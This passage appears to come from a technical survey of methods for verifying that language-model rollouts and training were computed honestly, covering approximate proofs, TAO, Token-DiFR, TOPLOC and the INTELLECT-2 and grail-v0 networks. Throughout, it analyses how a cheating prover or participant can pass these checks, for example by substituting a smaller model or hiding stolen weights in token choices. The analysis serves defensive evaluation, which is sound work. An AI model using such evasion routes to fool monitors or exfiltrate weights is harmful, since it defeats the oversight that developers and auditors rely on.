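Here d is the highest power of any one variable, and |S| is the number of possible challenges. The constant c depends on d and the number system. For d = 2, it is about 5.86 with real numbers and 3.97 with complex numbers. The first term is the same as in the exact protocol. The second is small only if Δ is vastly larger than δ.

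Δ has to be so large because a cheating prover can reduce an error gradually. In the exact protocol, a false claim stays false unless a challenge happens to hit a point where the two polynomials agree. With a tolerance, the error only has to become small. Suppose it is currently E, and d = 2. The prover adds

2E(x − ½)²

to the honest polynomial. This adds E/2 at 0 and E/2 at 1, which accounts for the whole error, so the check passes. At a challenge of 0.6, the added amount is only 0.02E. The tolerance has halved in the meantime, so the error has shrunk 25-fold in relation to it.

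If the challenges are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error typically shrinks about 7.4-fold per round, or 2⁸⁷-fold over 30 rounds. A prover could therefore start with an error about 10²⁶ times the tolerance and have a reasonable chance of passing. The theorem of Bitan and colleagues limits what any such strategy can achieve over all the rounds together.

Bitan and colleagues calculate the precision needed for a sum of about a billion products, with v = 30 and d = 2, in complex numbers. For the verifier to reject a false claim at least half the time, Δ must be 2¹¹¹ times δ. For the chance of accepting a false claim to fall below 2⁻³⁰, Δ must be 2²²⁷ times δ. The usual 32-bit format has only 24 significant bits, so the prover and verifier cannot exchange messages at a GPU's normal precision. Bitan and colleagues suggest adding two 64-bit words to each number to provide the 111 bits.

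The requirement grows with the size of the computation. To keep the second term below one quarter, the formula needs

Δ/δ ≥ (v + 1) · 2^(c(v + 2))

Each additional variable doubles the number of terms in the sum, which adds about four bits with complex numbers or six with real ones. For v = 30, this simple version gives 132 bits with complex numbers. Bitan and colleagues lowered that to 111 by optimizing the bound numerically.

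A language model is a long chain of matrix products and nonlinear functions, but the theorem covers only a single sum. Exact proof systems handle such a chain by reducing a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer before it at a random point. Bitan and colleagues leave the extension to many layers for future work because a polynomial in many variables can be large at one point and tiny almost everywhere else. Suppose the last entry in a table of 2³⁰ values is wrong by 1. The error at a general point is then x₁x₂···x₃₀, which is typically around 10⁻¹³ when the coordinates are chosen at random between 0 and 1. An exact check would reject any nonzero error, but an approximate check would accept this one, so a single falsified logit could again pass.

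Nobody yet knows how many extra bits a proof of a whole model would need. A complete system would also need a commitment scheme that works with approximate values.

Publishing a proof for anyone to check later increases the precision further. Proof systems usually do this with the Fiat–Shamir transform, which derives each challenge from a hash of the earlier messages. A cheating prover can then change a message slightly and compute the hash again until it gives a convenient challenge. In complex numbers, the bound for a single round is

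d/|S| + 2 · (δ/Δ)^(1/(vd))

For v = 30 and d = 2, reducing the second term to 2⁻⁴⁰ would require a ratio of 2²⁴⁶⁰. Bitan and colleagues describe a cheating strategy that comes close to this bound, so better analysis alone will not improve the bound much.

Even an efficient approximate proof would not show which token the engine sampled when the random value falls very close to the boundary between two tokens. In such cases, the relation would have to accept either token or use an exact computation to determine the choice.

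### Logging the rounding choices

Other methods require a proof only if someone objects. In an optimistic system, the developer publishes commitments and an auditor repeats the computation. If their results differ, a procedure narrows the dispute to a small piece of the computation that a judge can check. However, two honest parties with different GPUs will also get different results.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh addressed numerical differences between GPUs in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer computes at a higher precision than the result needs, then rounds the intermediate results to the target format. These differences appear only in the last few high-precision digits, so rounding usually removes them.

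Rounding can give different results on two GPUs when a value lies near a midpoint between two numbers in the target format. In BF16, for example, if one GPU computes 256.9999 and another computes 257.0001, the results round to 256 and 258. The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down when a value is close to a midpoint, and the auditor follows the log. Values far from a midpoint need no entry, which keeps the log smaller.

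With this method, three different NVIDIA GPUs exactly reproduced the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, in 32-bit precision. Because honest runs match exactly, the two parties can compare hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first step where the runs diverged. For 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 comparisons.

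The same idea could make a trainer's gradient or an engine's logits reproducible on another type of GPU, but it slows the arithmetic at every step and requires a log. A dishonest developer could also log false rounding directions, so the auditor should follow an entry only if the recomputed value is close to a midpoint. The developer can then control the rounding only of values that different GPUs, run honestly, could round either way.

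Liang and colleagues object to this kind of audit because it exposes private weights and data or requires as much computation as the original training. A developer could limit the exposure by choosing a trusted auditor, but outsiders would then have to rely on that auditor's report.

### Error limits for each operation

*TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural networks run on other people's hardware, accepts small numerical differences instead of removing them. It sets a separate limit on them for each operation, such as a matrix product or a softmax, and uses two kinds of limits.

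A theoretical limit covers the worst case under the IEEE floating-point standard. For a sum of n products, a standard bound on the rounding error is about

n · u · Σ |aᵢbᵢ|

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit precision. For 4,096 products, n · u is 0.00024. Errors in practice have different signs and partly cancel, so a typical total grows with the square root of n and is about 64 times smaller. The worst-case limit never rejects honest work that follows the standard, but it leaves a dishonest provider considerable room.

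An empirical limit comes from running the same operations on several types of GPUs and recording how much the results differ. In TAO's tests, empirical limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. Empirical limits depend on the hardware and inputs used for calibration, so an unusual result could exceed them even if it was computed honestly.

If a challenger disputes an output, the two parties divide the model's computation into parts and find one where they agree on the inputs but not on the outputs. They repeat this within that part until a single operation remains. Then either a judge checks the operation against the theoretical limit, or a small committee recomputes it and votes using the empirical limit. Because both parties agree on this operation's inputs, errors from earlier layers do not affect the decision.

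TAO runs ordinary GPU kernels and added 0.3 percent to the running time of Qwen3-8B in 32-bit precision. Its developers also tried to change the outputs of image, language and diffusion models while staying within the empirical limits, and every attempt failed. This is encouraging for single outputs, but they did not test whether errors within the limits could add up over many training steps.

The protocol also depends on someone recomputing the result before the deadline for objections. If nobody does, a false output becomes final. For a private model, the challenger has to be someone the developer has given the weights to.

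## Replay checks on rollouts, in tests and in live networks

A verifier who has the weights can check a rollout without a proof by running the model over the finished text. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of this pass at three to five times that of generation. Two networks have used such checks on rollouts generated on strangers' computers.

### One token under Token-DiFR

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues presented Token-DiFR, the seeded test behind statement (5). Like SGLang's deterministic mode, vLLM adds seeded Gumbel noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. With T for the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters,

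total = logit + T × noise

The verifier adds the same noise, so any disagreement about the token must come from the logits.

The table shows one position with made-up numbers and a temperature of 1.

| Token | Noise | Engine's logit | Engine's total | Verifier's logit | Verifier's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| "then" | 0.62 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.49 | 2.11 |
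| "thus" | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 1.30 |

The engine outputs "then". The verifier's logits differ from the engine's by at most 0.03, but that is enough to give "so" the highest total. A token's score is its margin below the verifier's highest total, which is 2.13 − 2.11 = 0.02 for "then" and would be 0.83 for "thus".

If the verifier's top-p filter excludes the recorded token, the margin is infinite, which is another reason to cap it. The threshold for a batch's average margin is a value that only a small share of honest batches, such as 1 percent, exceed.

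### Honest runs and altered ones

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 chat prompts and up to 512 tokens per response. The reference was vLLM in BF16 on H200 GPUs. Other honest runs used A100s, split the model across four GPUs, or generated the text with Hugging Face's software. Each altered run changed one setting, such as the seed or the precision of the weights.

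About 99 percent of tokens matched in every honest run of the two 8-billion-parameter models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model, 97 percent matched on a single A100 and 95 percent with Hugging Face's software. A high match rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because 76 to 85 percent of tokens matched even with the wrong seed. At many positions, one token has almost all the probability and is chosen regardless of the noise.

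Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a random altered batch scores higher than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with 4-bit weights, the AUC was 0.999 with 300 tokens. It fell to 0.977 when they counted only thresholds that reject fewer than 1 percent of honest batches, so a verifier that allows few false alarms would benefit from more tokens. Reliably detecting a change to the KV cache alone, quantized to FP8, took up to 10,000 tokens.

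Changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from different GPU types. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average margin was about 0.02 both in honest text from an A100 and in text from an H200 with an FP8 cache. Honest text from Hugging Face's software averaged 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for the run with 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main comparison and say that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable. When the verifier used the same GPUs and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change.

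Many trainers also use Hugging Face's software to compute p. A verifier that replayed rollouts with the trainer's program could therefore flag the ordinary training-inference mismatch as tampering, at least in a mixture-of-experts model, so the reference program has to resemble the inference engine.

Rare false tokens are harder to detect. In one test, the sampler picked at random between the two most probable tokens 1 percent of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average margin did not reveal this, but an average that counted only extreme margins did with 10,000 tokens, about 100 of which were random picks. Honest runs also have extreme margins. In the reference run of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 100,000 had a margin above 4.28, so a training step with ten million tokens would contain about 100 such tokens. A verifier therefore cannot treat a single large margin as evidence of fraud,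 and a hint of a few tokens could go undetected.

Karvonen and colleagues queried five companies' public Llama 3.1 8B services, using greedy decoding so that no seed was needed. Two services scored close to the level expected for their advertised precision. The other three scored higher, but at least two used an older template for formatting the conversation, which probably explains much of the difference. A verifier needs an exact specification of the prompt before it can draw conclusions about the model from a high score.

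### Fingerprints of the model's activations

When two models choose the same token, the token can't distinguish them, but their activations, the numbers that pass between layers, still differ. Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compares short summaries of these activations. The provider and verifier share a random matrix that compresses the thousands of activations at a position into perhaps eight numbers. Random projections of this kind approximately preserve distances, so sets of activations that are far apart usually have summaries that are far apart. The provider sends its summary with the text, and the verifier recomputes it for comparison.

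The next table compares the two methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, again counting only thresholds that reject fewer than 1 percent of honest batches.

| Altered setting | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 with 300 tokens | 0.985 with 2 tokens |
| FP8 KV cache | 0.930 with 3,000 tokens | 0.998 with 16 tokens |
| Wrong seed | 0.998 with 100 tokens | 0.506 with 16 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 with 10,000 tokens | 0.507 with 16 tokens |

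Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens to detect a change in the model's arithmetic. It cannot detect a wrong seed or temperature, because these affect only which tokens the engine picks, not the activations the model computes for those tokens.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a different summary. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and their positions in that layer. Rounding affects large activations less than small ones, which can be what remains when two nearly equal numbers cancel. When the activations at the 2,048th token of 2,000 responses were recomputed, the exponents matched for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest, compared with 91.5 percent of all 4,096.

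TOPLOC stores these values as a polynomial to save space. For example, if position 2 has the value 7 and position 5 has the value 13, both lie on the line 3 + 2x, so the provider can store only 3 and 2, without the positions. A verifier who finds the same large activations computes 3 + 2·2 = 7 and 3 + 2·5 = 13. If the verifier's large activation is at position 9 instead, the line gives 21, which usually won't match the value there. TOPLOC does the same with 128 points and uses remainders to keep the arithmetic exact. The record takes 258 bytes.

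The verifier compares the stored values with its own. For BF16, it accepts a record if

- no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, and
- where the exponents match, the fraction bits differ by at most 10 on average, with a median of at most 8.

BF16 fractions run from 0 to 127, so a difference of 8 is about 3 to 6 percent of the value, which is a generous limit. In honest runs across different GPUs and attention kernels, up to 28 exponents differed, and the average fraction difference reached 6.3, fairly close to the limit. At least 125 exponents differed when a different model had generated the text, and at least 67 when the provider had secretly added an instruction to the prompt. This wide gap between honest and altered runs is better evidence for the check than the lack of false alarms, because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after studying honest runs like these.

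Replay checks can miss small changes. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow gap between FP8 and BF16, and they expect minor prompt edits and slight gradient updates to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models failed to detect quantization. A malicious customer could also make an honest provider's correct work fail the check by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors.

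### INTELLECT-2

The INTELLECT-2 run used TOPLOC to check rollouts from volunteers. Jaghouar and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and generated 4,096 rollouts for each round of training. The volunteers sampled with vLLM in BF16, and creating TOPLOC records during sampling slowed them by about 1 percent. Trusted validators then replayed a random selection of the submitted rollouts, usually within a minute. Only accepted files reached the trainer. If a file failed, the volunteer was penalized and removed from the network.

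TOPLOC checked the model's computation, and other checks covered the sampling. Besides applying the rules about end markers and the choice of problems, validators looked at the probabilities that the correct model assigned to the recorded tokens. If the correct model generated the text, these probabilities should cluster near 1 and become rarer toward 0. If a smaller model generated it, the correct model assigns some of the tokens very low probabilities, which form a second cluster near 0.

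Jaghouar and colleagues do not report which thresholds they used for TOPLOC, how many rollouts failed, or whether anyone tried to cheat. The successful training run shows that the system was practical, but it is little evidence of how much fraud the checks would have caught.

Their trainer recomputed the log-probabilities because they found the ones from vLLM numerically unstable. A rollout could therefore pass validation even though its logged probabilities were too inaccurate for the update. A limit loose enough to allow for differences between GPUs may be too loose to certify q.

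Two months later, Prime Intellect, the company behind the run, published one figure on errors in its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). The release describes a network of more than 1,250 GPUs that generated four million reasoning examples for later training. TOPLOC now also checked Gumbel sampling, and verification was 25 times more efficient than repeating the work. The company penalized participants 37 times and reports this as a false positive rate of 0.000925 percent, which is 37 divided by four million. The release does not explain how the company knew that all 37 penalties were mistaken. It also does not estimate how many false samples passed, and the false positive rate cannot show this, because a check that accepted every sample would have a rate of zero.

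### grail-v0 and its 148 bits

Templar Research built a similar network, grail-v0, and used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The network works in windows of about six minutes. Participants generate rollouts in one window, and validators check them in the next, while the trainer is already using them. A false rollout can therefore change the model before anyone detects it. Templar Research argues that the damage is limited to one window and reports that it did not destabilize training. To certify the run, though, the developer would have to undo the update or disclose the failed check.

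The network's main check compresses the activations at a token into a single number, called a sketch. The participant takes the 32 largest activations and sorts each into one of 16 size classes, keeping its sign, so each activation becomes a whole number from −15 to 15. The classes are narrow for small activations and wide for large ones, so ordinary rounding rarely changes the class. The participant then multiplies each class number by a random coefficient between −127 and 127 and adds up the results. The coefficients come from randomness that the validator shares.

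With three activations instead of 32, suppose the classes are 12, −9 and 7 and the coefficients are 40, −15 and 100. The sketch is

12·40 + (−9)·(−15) + 7·100 = 1,315

If the validator's GPU puts the third activation in class 8 instead of 7, its sketch is 1,415. The validator accepts differences of up to 50 for early tokens. It accepts larger differences for later tokens because numerical differences accumulate in the cache. It would reject this difference of 100 at the start of a response, but could accept it near the end.

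Templar Research calculates that forging the sketches is practically impossible. A sketch can be any whole number from −60,960 to 60,960, which is 121,921 values. With a tolerance of 100, the validator accepts 201 of them, or 0.16 percent. It checks 16 positions, so a random guess succeeds at all of them with a probability of

(201 / 121,921)¹⁶ ≈ 2⁻¹⁴⁸

Templar Research describes this as 148 bits of security and compares it with the 128 bits common in cryptography. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the same figure for each token's 4-byte sketch. Four bytes hold only 32 bits, so the figure can apply only to the 16 positions combined.

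The calculation assumes that a forger picks uniformly from all possible values, but real sketches cluster around zero because their 32 terms partly cancel. If the coefficients are evenly distributed, the standard deviation is at most about 6,200. A forger who always submits 0 would then pass at one position about 1.3 percent of the time. That reduces the security to about 100 bits, still ample against someone who knows nothing about the activations.

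A cheating participant would normally know much more, because they could run a similar model. Suppose this model has the same 32 largest activations and puts all but one in the correct class, with the last off by one class. The sketch is then wrong by one coefficient, and 201 of the 255 possible coefficients are within the tolerance. The participant therefore passes 79 percent of the time if only one position has such an error, and 2.2 percent of the time, or about 5.5 bits of security, if all 16 positions do.

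The most similar model available is usually the previous checkpoint. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity* states that the check prevents participants from submitting rollouts from outdated checkpoints, but the 148-bit calculation cannot support this. Nazemi and colleagues found that only 1.2 percent of BF16 weights had changed after four updates, so many activations may stay in the same class. Supporting the claim would require measuring how often rollouts from the previous checkpoint pass the check.

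### Consistent text and generated text

The participants in Templar Research's network who ran the required model over a smaller model's text did not have to guess any sketches, because the required model computed valid ones. The check therefore provides zero bits of security against this approach.

With H for the function that computes the activations, a fingerprint a is consistent with the text y if

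a = H(θ, x, y)

This condition contains no seed and no sampling step, unlike y = Sample(F, θ, x, r) in statement (1), so anyone with the weights can satisfy it for any text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a solution would have to inspect the sampling itself. Activation-DiFR's failure to detect a wrong seed is experimental evidence of the same limitation. Fingerprints can still be useful against a provider who wants to save money, because creating them requires running the expensive model. They offer much less protection against someone who wants to choose the training text.

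Templar Research responded by adding checks on the probabilities of the recorded tokens. The most useful measure was the 10th percentile of these probabilities, which validators compute for the whole response and separately for the beginning. Honest responses occasionally fail these checks, so the network bans a participant only if a significant share of their sampled rollouts fail. A failed sketch leads to an immediate ban of about two hours. Templar Research says it has not formally ruled out all attacks that involve a second model.

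The two networks use different descriptions of what honest probabilities look like. Jaghouar and colleagues treat a second cluster near zero as a sign that a smaller model wrote the text. Templar Research considers two clusters normal for large models and expects a smaller model's text to have only the cluster near zero. The shape may depend on the model and the task, so a rule from one network may not work in another. Training can also change the shape. In Jaghouar and colleagues' preliminary runs, the model's choices first became more predictable and later less so, so a profile of honest text from the start of a run could become outdated.

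A cheater can also tune a model to pass checks that use only probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B and then adjusted the temperature until the average log-probability of its text matched the original model's. A detector based on this average did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

A seeded check that tolerates rounding still leaves the developer some choice over the rollout. If about 1 percent of tokens differ between honest programs, a rollout of 10,000 tokens has around 100 positions where either of two tokens could be explained by rounding. Choosing the other token at any of these positions can change the rest of the response. A dishonest developer could generate many variants from one seed this way and keep the most convenient.

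Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied how much data a compromised server could smuggle out by using this freedom to hide it in its choice of tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the seeded check limited the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, which would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The limit protects well against stealing weights, which takes trillions of bits. But selecting a response that only one in 100 would match takes about seven bits per rollout, so the same limit may not prevent it.

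### Statistical acceptance compared with a proof

Replay checks are fast enough to use today, work with ordinary engines, need little extra data, and accept results from different GPUs. However, they don't provide the assurance of a sound proof, which limits the chance that any cheating strategy succeeds, including ones nobody has thought of. Their error rates, like TAO's empirical limits, were measured on particular models, GPUs and kinds of tampering. A new strategy can have a completely different error rate, as Templar Research discovered.

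*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) combines elements of both. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then opens only those along a few random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. The security argument depends on models with different behaviour having clearly different intermediate values, so the method gives less protection against a close copy of the right model. Anchuri and colleagues recommend it for repeated audits and for providers who face penalties if caught.

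Both conditions fit a network of paid volunteers. Suppose a validator checks 5 percent of a participant's rollouts and recognizes 90 percent of the false ones it checks. Each false rollout then has a 4.5 percent chance of being detected. Someone who submits 100 of them to save computing costs has a 99 percent chance of being caught, and cheating loses money on average if the penalty is more than about 22 times the saving on one rollout. But someone who needs only one false rollout to influence the model has a 95.5 percent chance of escaping detection, and may not care about the penalty.

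These networks also differ from a proof of training in who checks whom. In INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0, the operator runs the trainer and checks the volunteers who sample. In a company's own training run, the company controls both sampling and training, and an outsider needs to check the work. If the weights are private, the outsider cannot run these checks and has to rely on a trusted auditor or ask for a proof that the replay was correct. That proof would again have to include the model's computation on every rollout it covers.
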